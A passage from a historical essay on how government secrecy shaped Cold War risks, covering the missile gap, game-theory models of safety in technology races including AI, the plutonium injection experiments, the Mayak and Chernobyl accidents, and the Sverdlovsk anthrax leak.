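On 26 August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. *The Soviet ICBM Program* (CIA, 1957) concluded that the missile had extremely high priority and that Moscow might already be developing it on a "crash" basis. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", in which the Soviet Union would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground.

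The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* gives forecasts from late 1957, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives those from 1960. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) contains the government's sharp revision of September 1961. According to Dwayne Day's *Of myths and missiles*, the Soviet Union had only four ICBMs at that time.

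| Estimate of Soviet ICBMs | CIA | Army and Navy | Air Force | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made in late 1957, for 1960 | 100 | – | 500 | 2 |
| Made in 1960, for mid-1961 | 150 | 50 | 200 | about 4 |
| Made in September 1961, for that year | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 4 |

Soviet secrecy did much to cause the error. The Soviet Union closed most of its territory to foreigners, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spies with access to its missile programmes, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took advantage of this in February 1959 by announcing that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and by June CIA analysts had accepted the claim. When his son asked why he exaggerated, Khrushchev replied that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power.

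American interests also affected estimates of Soviet missile strength. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, gave the highest, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Until January 1960 the Pentagon's figures described what the Soviet Union could build rather than what it probably would build. A CIA official, in *Some Animadversions Regarding the Matter of the 'Missile Gap'*, thought it unlikely that Moscow could have even 200 missiles ready by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. Day rejects the common story that officials had kept him uninformed until he became president.

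Satellites eventually settled whether there was a missile gap. The first successful flight of the Corona spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. But to show that missiles were absent, analysts needed photographs of every place where they might be. By September 1961 they believed they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where missiles were most likely to be, and they had found very few launch sites. They inferred that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were too cumbersome, and to wait for a better model.

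### What Ellsberg could not tell RAND

Ellsberg and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, believed they were trying to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. He told The Real News Network that in August 1961 he heard that General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber and missile force, believed there were 1,000 Soviet ICBMs. The next month, Pentagon officials told him that the Soviet Union had four, and let him see a new estimate based on satellite photographs, although he lacked the clearance for it.

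The official estimate was 10 to 25 launchers, though its lower end allowed for only a token salvo from a few. Even 25 were far too few for the attack that RAND had been studying. Ellsberg could not tell his colleagues, because only a handful of people at RAND had clearance for the satellite programme and they would all have lost their access to secrets if the news had spread. The rest continued to plan for an attack by missiles that did not exist. American compartmentation thus kept the experts best placed to reconsider American strategy from correcting a mistake that Soviet secrecy had helped create.

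The public soon learned the general conclusion. In a speech on 21 October 1961, which Ellsberg had influenced, Deputy Secretary of Defence Roswell Gilpatric signalled to Moscow that Washington knew there was no missile gap. The United States then had about forty ICBMs.

But Washington had already responded to the Soviet successes of 1957 by starting or speeding up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Ellsberg recalled that Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, could justify no more than about 400 of the new Minuteman missiles but thought Congress would impeach him if he bought fewer than 1,000. The Air Force wanted at least 1,600. A government group that reviewed American forces after the new estimate asked whether they were adequate, but not whether there might be too many. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs.

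Ellsberg thinks Khrushchev would gladly have agreed to low limits, because he wanted to cut military spending. Belfield estimates that the mistaken fear brought the build-up forward by about five years. Both claims call for some caution, because the September 1961 estimate still said that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBM launchers as soon as practicable, and the Soviet Union did build a large force later in the decade. Americans were badly wrong about how many missiles existed in 1961, but Moscow might still have built them later without the American build-up.

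Correcting the mistake in public also carried a risk. Belfield, drawing on Ellsberg, suggests that Gilpatric's speech humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba. That is a plausible reason for sending them there, although Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion.

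Belfield chose these cases because the fears proved wrong. He acknowledges errors in the other direction, such as the American estimate that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, when it took four years. A government that assumed its rivals were idle whenever it couldn't see them would sometimes be badly surprised.

### A model in which knowledge is dangerous

Even if ignorance drove both build-ups, more information might not have made the world safer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) found that more information does not necessarily make a race safer, using a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI. The model also applies to other technologies where coming first brings a large advantage.

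Each team has a capability, set at random between 0 and a maximum called µ. It then chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works without a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.6, for example, has a 40 per cent chance of causing one.

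A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", *e*. The team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose there are two teams, enmity is 1 and capabilities run from 0 to 1. One team happens to have a capability of 0.9.

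If neither team knows either team's capability, both choose the same safety level, *s*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, and winning is worth *s* more than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* is one half, so the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

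If each team knows only its own capability, then in equilibrium each sets its safety level at half that capability. The stronger team, with a capability of 0.9, chooses a safety level of 0.45 and wins, with a 55 per cent risk of disaster. It makes the same choice whether its rival is weak or almost as capable.

If both capabilities are public, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. With enmity at its maximum, a rival with a capability of 0.3 loses nothing by dropping every precaution, so its score is also 0.3. The leader can keep a safety level of 0.6 without losing the race, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. If the rival's capability is 0.8, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 per cent.

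Publishing capabilities therefore makes the race safer when the teams are far apart and much more dangerous when they are close. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk in this example is 67 per cent whether information is private or public. If µ is 2 instead of 1, so that capability matters more than cutting corners, the average risk is 33 per cent with private information and 42 per cent with public information. If µ stays at 1 but enmity falls to 0.5, public information is safer, with an average risk of 42 per cent compared with 56 per cent for private information.

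A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weaker still. Pairs of weak teams become rarer as the range of capabilities grows. When teams also know each other's capabilities, two strong teams will take large risks too if their capabilities are close.

In the model, the risk is always lowest when no government knows any government's capability, including its own, and in the last two examples it is zero. This has little practical use, because governments usually know something about their own laboratories. They can more realistically choose whether to let a rival see those laboratories.

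### When luck can decide the race

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the higher score always wins. Real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but gave the team with the lower score some chance. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first team wins with probability

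*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A team whose score is 0.2 higher wins about 60 per cent of the time when *m* is 2 and 98 per cent of the time when *m* is 20. Cutting corners gains a team little when luck matters most, so risk is usually lower when *m* is low.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors found that public information is safer than private information unless the race is highly decisive. In their main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness, *m*, rises above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 wins about 77 per cent of the time. Below that level, the benefit of discovering a wide gap outweighs the danger of discovering a narrow one. Above it, two hostile states that learn they are nearly level have a strong reason to abandon precautions.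 They expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and early research, when nobody knows which approach will work, and high near the finish or when a technology improves on an existing one.

They find examples of both effects. They think the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race if it had credibly shared its real capabilities. Sputnik, by contrast, publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and Washington hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa avoided provoking a race by secretly building its six nuclear weapons, which it dismantled around 1990.

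The missile example fits the model only loosely. In the model, each state knows its own strength and has no false beliefs about its rival's, but the Americans thought they were behind when they were ahead. The "disaster" in the model is also an accident or other harm from using an unsafe technology, while the main dangers of the missile gap were large arsenals and war.

Neither model lets a team decide whether to race, a limitation that Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge and that is serious for these cases. Einstein regretted helping to start the bomb project, and Ellsberg regretted helping to build support for more missiles. Neither was mainly worried that engineers had skipped a safety check. If good information stops a government from starting a crash programme, the benefit may be much larger than either model can show.

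The models also assume that states adjust as soon as they learn how far ahead or behind they are. By late 1944 the Americans knew they were far ahead of Germany. According to the models, they should then have spent more on safety, but Groves kept up the pace. The first test took place two months after Germany surrendered, without an outside review of the calculation that the atmosphere would not burn. In 1961 the Americans learned that they were well ahead of the Soviet Union but kept buying missiles. In both cases, the government learned of its lead after it had built factories and made promises to Congress or the armed services.

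A wide gap may not calm the state that is behind, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of risky technology races, a weaker state that is only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up. Between bitter enemies, a capable state that is far behind may gamble, so the shared risk can fall when it catches up. If Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs, he was taking this kind of gamble.

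The cases and the models together support a limited version of Bohr's claim. Secrecy between states can start or speed up a race that neither side needs, and learning early that a rival is far behind can prevent one. Learning that a rival is close may make both sides hurry, especially near the finish. The state that is behind also has a reason to hide that fact. Khrushchev could have calmed the Americans in 1959 by letting inspectors count his missiles, but that would have revealed how few he had.

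## Nuclear accidents and human experiments kept secret

Khrushchev hid a weakness from a rival, but governments have also hidden harm from the people who suffered it, which is much harder to defend as a way of keeping knowledge from an enemy. Both the United States and the Soviet Union hid such harm in their nuclear programmes. Many of the records are now public, so readers can compare a democracy with a dictatorship.

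### What doctors told the plutonium patients

The Manhattan Project's medical staff had to set limits on how much plutonium a worker could safely absorb. According to the Nuclear Museum, they decided in 1944 that their data were not good enough and planned to inject hospital patients with plutonium. Between April 1945 and July 1947, doctors injected eighteen people at hospitals in Rochester, Chicago, California and Oak Ridge. They also gave uranium to six other patients and polonium to five, and nobody expected the injections to help the patients.

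In 1994 President Bill Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). Its 1995 report reconstructed what patients at each hospital had been told about the injections. A physician who said he had injected Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties at Oak Ridge, reported that nobody had obtained Cade's consent. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients" but might help others, which wrongly implied that it might help them too. Patients in California were apparently told that the substance resembled others used to control growth, and some may have been told nothing. All the evidence from Rochester suggested that none of the plutonium or uranium patients there knew about the experiment.

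The committee could not establish whether the plutonium had physically injured anyone. Doctors tried to choose patients who would die before it could give them cancer, but they misdiagnosed some, and a few lived for more than twenty years. The uranium experiment at Rochester was worse, because its doctors were looking for the smallest dose that caused detectable damage, which they reportedly found in the sixth patient.

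Secrecy was probably not the main reason for the lack of consent. American doctors in the 1940s quite often experimented on patients without telling them. Plutonium was a secret, so a doctor in 1945 could not have explained everything, but he could still have asked for volunteers. The doctors who gave polonium to patients at Rochester worked in the same secret project, and they reportedly described "the general problem" and asked who was willing. Later, members of the public wrote to the government to volunteer for radiation research.

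### "A devastating lawsuit"

A few weeks before the Atomic Energy Commission began work on 1 January 1947, Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the Chicago patients. He thought it revealed nothing that the secrecy rules still protected. On 28 February a declassification officer at the commission disagreed, in a document that ACHRE later found at Oak Ridge. The officer noted that the report contained no statement of consent, and feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity it would bring.

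On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood Jr. of the commission made this a general policy. In a memorandum, he told officials not to release any document on human experiments that might have an "adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits", and to classify such documents as secret. Deseret News' *smoking gun targets radiation tests* (1994) printed the wording. These reasons concern the commission's reputation and money, and have nothing to do with a foreign enemy.

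By mid-May, according to a note that ACHRE cites, declassification staff were applying the policy to routine checks on workers and to accidents in which plutonium had entered someone's body, as well as to experiments. A colonel then told them that only deliberate experiments needed to stay secret. In July an official at Argonne, the commission's laboratory near Chicago, asked again about releasing the plutonium reports. She said the heads of the laboratory's biology and health divisions saw no danger to the national interest. The commission refused because the patients had received plutonium for reasons other than treatment.

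In the same year, the commission's general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote two letters setting strict rules for future experiments. The April letter required some expectation of benefit to the patient, and two doctors had to certify in writing that the patient understood and agreed. The November letter required the patient's own "informed consent in writing". But the commission also used these rules to decide which old experiments it could reveal. Those that broke the rules had to stay secret, so the patients with the strongest grounds for complaint were the least likely to find out.

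The commission also barely circulated the rules, even among its own researchers. The last plutonium patient, Elmer Allen, received his injection in July 1947, after the first letter. Two doctors attested that he had consented, so the letter may have had some effect, but they probably did not tell him that the injection could not help him. Between 1953 and 1957, Massachusetts General Hospital and the commission's Oak Ridge laboratory injected uranium into eleven dying patients who could not expect to benefit. At least three had kidney damage when they died. One of these had arrived unconscious and was never identified, so he could not have consented.

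If the commission had published its rules in 1947, a nurse, a relative or another doctor could have cited them. This is the best example in the American record of a case where openness might have prevented a physical injury, although researchers can ignore published rules too.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) accepted that the government had good reasons for some of its secrecy. Security might have required hiding the names of certain materials, for example, and the restricted data law covered much of the weapons work around the experiments. But officials told the public that they kept secrets only for national security, while using other reasons among themselves. ACHRE found that their guidelines even protected the government's "prestige". In the early 1950s, researchers studying fallout from bomb tests used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn infants.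 The committee found documents that gave public relations as a reason for secrecy about this kind of work, but had trouble finding any that gave a security reason.

The surviving records are incomplete, so conclusions drawn from them are tentative. The Department of Energy, which inherited the commission's files, could find only fragments from the branches that had reviewed human research for release. The missing papers might have contained better reasons for secrecy, or more embarrassing ones.

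A secret 1950 report on the plutonium data became the basis for safety procedures that protected nuclear workers, but the public could not obtain it until 1971. When officials did follow-up studies in 1973, they still hid the purpose from two surviving patients and misled Allen's doctor and the relatives of patients who had died. A New Mexico newspaper identified several of the patients in 1993, and the full official account followed in 1995.

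### The explosion at Mayak

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a plant near the town of Kyshtym in the Urals that made plutonium for Soviet bombs. The Soviet government did not admit the explosion until June 1989. *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957* (Rabl, 2012) gives the contaminated area as 20,000 square kilometres, with 270,000 inhabitants. *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, in the Los Angeles Times, gives it as about 1,000 square kilometres. The figures probably differ because they are based on different thresholds for counting land as contaminated.

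The authorities moved about 10,000 people out over the next two years without telling them exactly why, according to Sky HISTORY. The last to leave had spent many months on contaminated land. A warning about which fields, wells and milk to avoid could have reduced the radiation they received without mentioning plutonium. Secrecy limited what people could do after the explosion, though it does not seem to have caused the explosion itself, which followed a failure of the tank's cooling system.

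Almost nobody outside the Soviet Union heard of the accident until 1976, when the exiled Soviet scientist Zhores Medvedev described it in New Scientist. American nuclear scientists doubted him, and some thought rumour had probably exaggerated a series of minor incidents. Soviet records later showed that Medvedev had been much closer to the truth, as *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts.

The CIA held reports of the accident for years before releasing some in November 1977, after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. The campaign group that obtained them accused the agency of hiding what it knew for nearly twenty years, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

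Rabl thinks that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the nuclear industry's image and avoid questions about Hanford, the American plutonium plant. But *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident*, a declassified CIA memo, dismisses most of the intelligence reports as "exaggerated or whimsical" hearsay and says that Medvedev greatly exaggerated. The agency certainly kept its reports secret, but it may not have understood them. Embarrassment over Hanford is a plausible motive, though intelligence agencies also withhold reports to protect their informants.

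Hanford also stored liquid waste in tanks, so its engineers clearly could have used the news that such a tank had exploded. None of Hanford's tanks exploded, and the secrecy does not seem to have caused a disaster in the United States.

The US Freedom of Information Act produced evidence of a Soviet accident more than eleven years before the Soviet government admitted it. But the act helps people who already know what to ask for. The plutonium patients could not request files about injections they had never heard of, and their families did not get a full official account until 48 years after the 1947 memorandum. The villagers near Mayak waited 32 years for their government to admit the explosion.

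### How Chernobyl's control rods could raise its power

In the late 1970s, visiting American nuclear officials asked their Soviet hosts about the accident in the Urals. According to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) file, the hosts replied that they knew nothing about it and that civilian power plants had never had such incidents. They may well have known nothing about Mayak, the site of the accident, which belonged to a different ministry. But in November 1975 an accident at a civilian power plant near Leningrad had destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity from an RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl.

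In an RBMK, uranium fuel sits in channels that run through a large stack of graphite. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. The graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to do so. Water flows through the channels to carry away heat and also absorbs some neutrons. Control rods absorb many more, so operators lower them to reduce the power and raise them to increase it.

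Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than liquid water, which made RBMK reactors unstable in some conditions. A rise in power boiled more water, which left more neutrons to split uranium and raised the power further.

The control rods could start this process. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of most rods, to keep water out of the space that the absorber left when an operator raised it. With the rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. An emergency shutdown then worked like this:

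1. The rod began to descend, and its graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel.
2. The graphite absorbed fewer neutrons than the water had, so the reaction sped up in the lower part of the core.
3. The absorbing part entered at the top and slowed the reaction there, but it took 18 seconds to travel the whole way down.
4. If the lower part of the core grew hot enough in the meantime, more water turned to steam and the reaction sped up further.

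This was harmless when enough rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbers started to work at once. Engineers measured the safety margin as the equivalent number of rods still in the core. Calculations after the accident showed that an emergency shutdown worked well with a margin of about thirty rods, but with only seven it sped up the reaction for the first eight seconds.

On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor were preparing to test whether a turbine could keep the cooling pumps running as it slowed down. They planned to run the test with the reactor producing at least 700 megawatts of heat, but the power unexpectedly fell to about 30. At low power, a reactor accumulates xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The operators withdrew more control rods to compensate and settled for 200 megawatts. Investigators later calculated that the equivalent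 of about eight control rods remained in the core.

At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons nobody has established. According to later calculations, the power increased several tens of times in about five seconds. The fuel burst, and steam ruptured the channels. The pressure partly lifted the plate above the core and jammed the control rods about halfway down.

### What the designers did not tell the operators

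Officials attributed the Leningrad accident to a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. A 1976 commission knew that the reactor's design was to blame and recommended work on a faster emergency shutdown. The people running other RBMK plants did not learn the real cause, according to a 1991 Soviet commission whose findings appear in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

They did receive new rules. Operators needed the chief engineer's permission to run with a margin below 26 rods, and had to shut the reactor down if it fell below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, wrote in *How it was* that Chernobyl's staff thought the limits were there to keep the power evenly spread through the core. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had reason to defend himself, but international investigators also concluded that the staff had not understood the danger.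 The operators knew the limit, but nobody had told them that the emergency shutdown might fail below it. They probably didn't know the margin during the test either, because the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes.

Another warning came in late 1983, when engineers starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth reactor at Chernobyl measured how much the control rods could increase power. The Kurchatov Institute in Moscow, which supervised the science behind the RBMK, warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In February 1984 the chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The limit never entered the operating procedures. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur.

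The 1984 letter makes Chernobyl a less clear case of secrecy than Mayak, since managers at the plant had received at least some warning. The international investigators also blamed poor communication and weak regulation rather than classification. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that quotes a longer history, describes at least thirteen earlier reactor accidents that officials treated as state secrets and hid even from the industry's own managers. The post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with what happened after Leningrad.

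There is better evidence that the weapons programme shaped the civilian one. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex and was responsible for the RBMK's design. Until 1984, the committee meant to supervise nuclear safety was also part of the ministry. A writer representing the reactor's scientific managers later admitted that years of running military reactors had convinced them that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety.

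The concealment continued after the explosion. In August 1986 a Soviet delegation told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had caused the accident by breaking the rules, and did not mention the defect in the rods. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), largely accepted this account in its first report. But some analysts struggled to reproduce the power surge from the Soviet data, so they looked for another cause. Western researchers seem to have been the first to suggest publicly that the rods were responsible. Soviet experts acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987.

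Outsiders with incomplete data had found in about a year what the designers had known since 1983. This is stronger evidence for Kantrowitz's view of outside critics than he offered in his essay, although the outsiders had the advantage of knowing where to look after the explosion.

INSAG's revised report of 1992, INSAG-7, moved much of the blame from the operators to the designers, though it did not assign exact shares. It listed the main causes as the reactor's physics, the design of the control rods and the staff's decision to bring the reactor into a state that no independent body had studied. INSAG also blamed a poor "safety culture" throughout the Soviet nuclear industry, from the designers to the regulators.

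INSAG dropped several of the accusations it had made against the operators in 1986. For example, no rule had forbidden them to run the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the procedures had allowed them to disable some of the safety systems they were accused of switching off improperly. But INSAG still thought the operators' critical actions were "most ill judged", above all their decision to change the test on the spot when the reactor was in the wrong condition. The Soviet commission of 1991 blamed them less and concluded that the design had made the severe consequences inevitable.

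### Would bad design have caused the accident anyway?

Much of what went wrong at Chernobyl did not depend on secrecy. The designers accepted the dangerous effect of steam because they wanted more energy from the fuel. Planners compared the RBMK with two other reactor types and found it the worst on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it because the equipment was easier to obtain. The fourth reactor went into service in December 1983 without a successful turbine test, which is why the staff were still attempting one in 1986. They had also run the reactor below the 15-rod limit for several hours on 25 April, so they might have ignored the limit even if someone had explained it better.

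I̶t is still likely that the right information would have changed the outcome.

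## The Soviet biological weapons programme and the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

The Soviet Union guarded its biological weapons even more closely than its nuclear ones, mainly because they were illegal. From 1975 it was breaking a treaty it had helped to write. Officials could not admit that the programme existed, even after anthrax leaked from a military plant in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

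### A treaty without inspectors

By the end of 1969 Britain had given up its biological weapons and President Nixon had renounced American ones. Britain proposed a treaty to ban them everywhere. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, but changed its position in 1971 and settled the final wording with the United States. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told a committee of Congress that the two countries dropped the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site inspections.

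The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Its members promise not to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons, but they may still study dangerous germs in order to protect people against them. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* notes that research on vaccines can closely resemble research on weapons. The treaty provided for no inspectors, who would in any case have had trouble telling the two apart.

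Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of their biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme dated from 1928, and by the late 1960s it was going badly. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives two likely reasons. Many commanders thought that nuclear weapons had made biological weapons unnecessary, and Soviet biology was still recovering from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist whose false theories Stalin and Khrushchev had imposed on the field.

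Yefim Smirnov and Yuri Ovchinnikov did the most to revive the programme. Smirnov, the general in charge, had believed in biological weapons for decades. Ovchinnikov, a gifted chemist who advised the Politburo, saw that the West was moving far ahead in genetics and seems to have decided that only the military would pay to catch up. He supposedly said that the party would give nothing for ten new medicines, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but almost all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed considered Ovchinnikov the most influential person in the decision. Several thought he had little interest in the weapons themselves.

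A top-secret order of 1971 called for the creation of Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health together ran 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven or eight factories that could start making weapons if a major war seemed close. Western governments learned the full scale of the programme only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*.

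Few Soviet officials knew about the programme either. It had its own special clearance, and Zilinskas thinks it highly likely that even on the General Staff only a handful of people knew an expansion was being discussed. Diplomats in the foreign ministry could not have warned against breaking a treaty unless someone had told them about the plan.

### What people in Sverdlovsk heard

Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. A walled military site there, Compound 19, produced germs for weapons. There had already been accidents in the Soviet programme. In 1937 a scientist unknowingly infected himself with plague and travelled to Moscow, where he and two others died before health officials contained the disease. In the early 1970s smallpox escaped from a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea and killed several people in a nearby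 port.

On 4 April 1979 people in the southern districts of Sverdlovsk began to fall ill with fever and a cough. Dossier Center's *Ужасы нашего городка* ("Horrors of Our Little Town"), an investigation of Russian weapons laboratories, quotes Roza Gazieva, who ran admissions at one of the hospitals. She remembered patients in the corridors and four deaths in one night. Doctors thought some of the dead had contracted pneumonia, and a laboratory confirmed anthrax only on 11 April.

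According to an account in Dawn, the military told neither the public nor the city's civilian authorities what had happened. Hospital managers were told only to prepare for an outbreak of some infectious disease. If this account is right, somebody in the army knew of or suspected a leak. Officers from the plant later said they knew of no leak.

Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on meat from infected animals. Posters warned against uninspected meat, and officials at checkpoints burned any they found in vehicles coming from the south. Health workers also gave antibiotics to patients' households and vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible in the worst-hit district. Fire crews washed trees and the outsides of buildings, which contaminated meat would not explain. Some local officials may have suspected another cause but been unable to say so.

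An early warning would probably have saved lives. Most of those who died fell ill a week or more after the leak, and at least 41 of the 66 deaths scientists later documented came after 11 April. If doctors had known on the first day that anthrax was in the air, they could have offered antibiotics to everyone downwind instead of waiting for someone in a household to fall ill.

The army could have given this warning without confessing to a weapons programme. The treaty allowed vaccine research, and officers at the plant eventually claimed they had been doing this work in 1979. The army could have made the same claim at the time and admitted to an accident. That would have aroused suspicion abroad, but so did the story about meat.

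### How seven scientists traced the leak

Reports of the epidemic reached the Western press early in 1980. American intelligence agencies blamed the military plant, but Soviet medical journals attributed the outbreak to contaminated meat. The Soviet explanation was somewhat plausible because farm animals in the region had been catching anthrax since before the 1917 revolution.

Matthew Meselson, a biologist at Harvard, had been asking to send independent scientists to Sverdlovsk. In 1988 two Soviet doctors came to the United States instead and presented figures for 96 cases. They said that 79 people had caught anthrax from food, 64 of whom died, and that 17 had caught it through the skin and survived. Meselson and three colleagues who attended found the doctors' account plausible but wanted more evidence.

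In 1988 good outside experts nearly accepted a false story about the Sverdlovsk leak because the Soviet government, which had invented it, also chose what they could see. They did not reach Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The case shows a limit to Kantrowitz's hope that outside experts would catch what insiders missed or hid.

Local medical officials told the team that the KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, Science, 1994) describes how the team reconstructed the epidemic from the evidence that remained. The Russian government had used KGB files to compile a list of 68 people who had died, so that it could compensate their families. The team checked this list against gravestones, lists of hospital patients and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies.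 The autopsies indicated that the victims had breathed in the germs, which eating contaminated meat could not explain. The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin led interviews with survivors and the friends and relatives of 43 people who had died, to find out where each patient had been in early April.

The team assembled data on 77 patients, of whom 66 had died and 11 had survived. It had enough information to map where 66 of the 77 probably spent their days. Fifty-seven of those mapped were in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military plant to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip but worked elsewhere. The remaining six included a truck driver, a pipe layer and a telephone worker, whose jobs might have taken them into the strip.

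Five patients who neither lived nor regularly worked in the south of the city helped to establish the date of the leak. They had all attended classes for army reservists at a base beside the plant. The classes began on Monday 2 April, so if the reservists caught anthrax at the base, they did so on that day or later. The epidemic had started by 4 April, when the first patient fell ill.

The scientists then obtained old weather records from the city's airport. Between those dates, the wind blew along the line of the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of readings.

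Animal deaths provided a separate check. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages, all on the same line, extended up to 50 kilometres into the countryside. A veterinary report recorded the first deaths in the farthest village on 5 April, three days after the wind had blown that way. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped from the plant into the air during the day on 2 April. The resulting outbreak of inhaled anthrax was the largest documented in humans.

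This is very strong evidence, because the patients, the wind and the animals all point to the same place and day, but it doesn't show what the plant was making or what went wrong. The usual explanation is that workers removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* adds that the machines then ran for several hours. Much of this story comes from Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992. His memoir, *Biohazard*, has a chapter on the accident, but his account is second-hand because the plant belonged to the army, not Biopreparat.

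The number of deaths is also uncertain. Witnesses have put it at about 105, and one article put it at as many as a thousand. Meselson and colleagues thought the government's list might include most or all of the dead. The higher figures have little support, but they are hard to disprove because the KGB seized the records.

Geneticists later studied tissue that pathologists had kept from the autopsies. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* places the main strain in a family found across Europe and Asia. That fits reports that Soviet scientists had found the strain in the Russian city of Kirov in the 1950s. The 2016 genome study found no signs of genetic engineering. Neither result could prove by itself where the anthrax came from, since a wild strain could also infect a cow. But a Soviet weapons plant would probably have used an unmodified strain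 in 1979, because Leitenberg reports that the country's stockpiles still consisted of unmodified germs in 1990.

### Why Soviet officials thought the Americans were cheating

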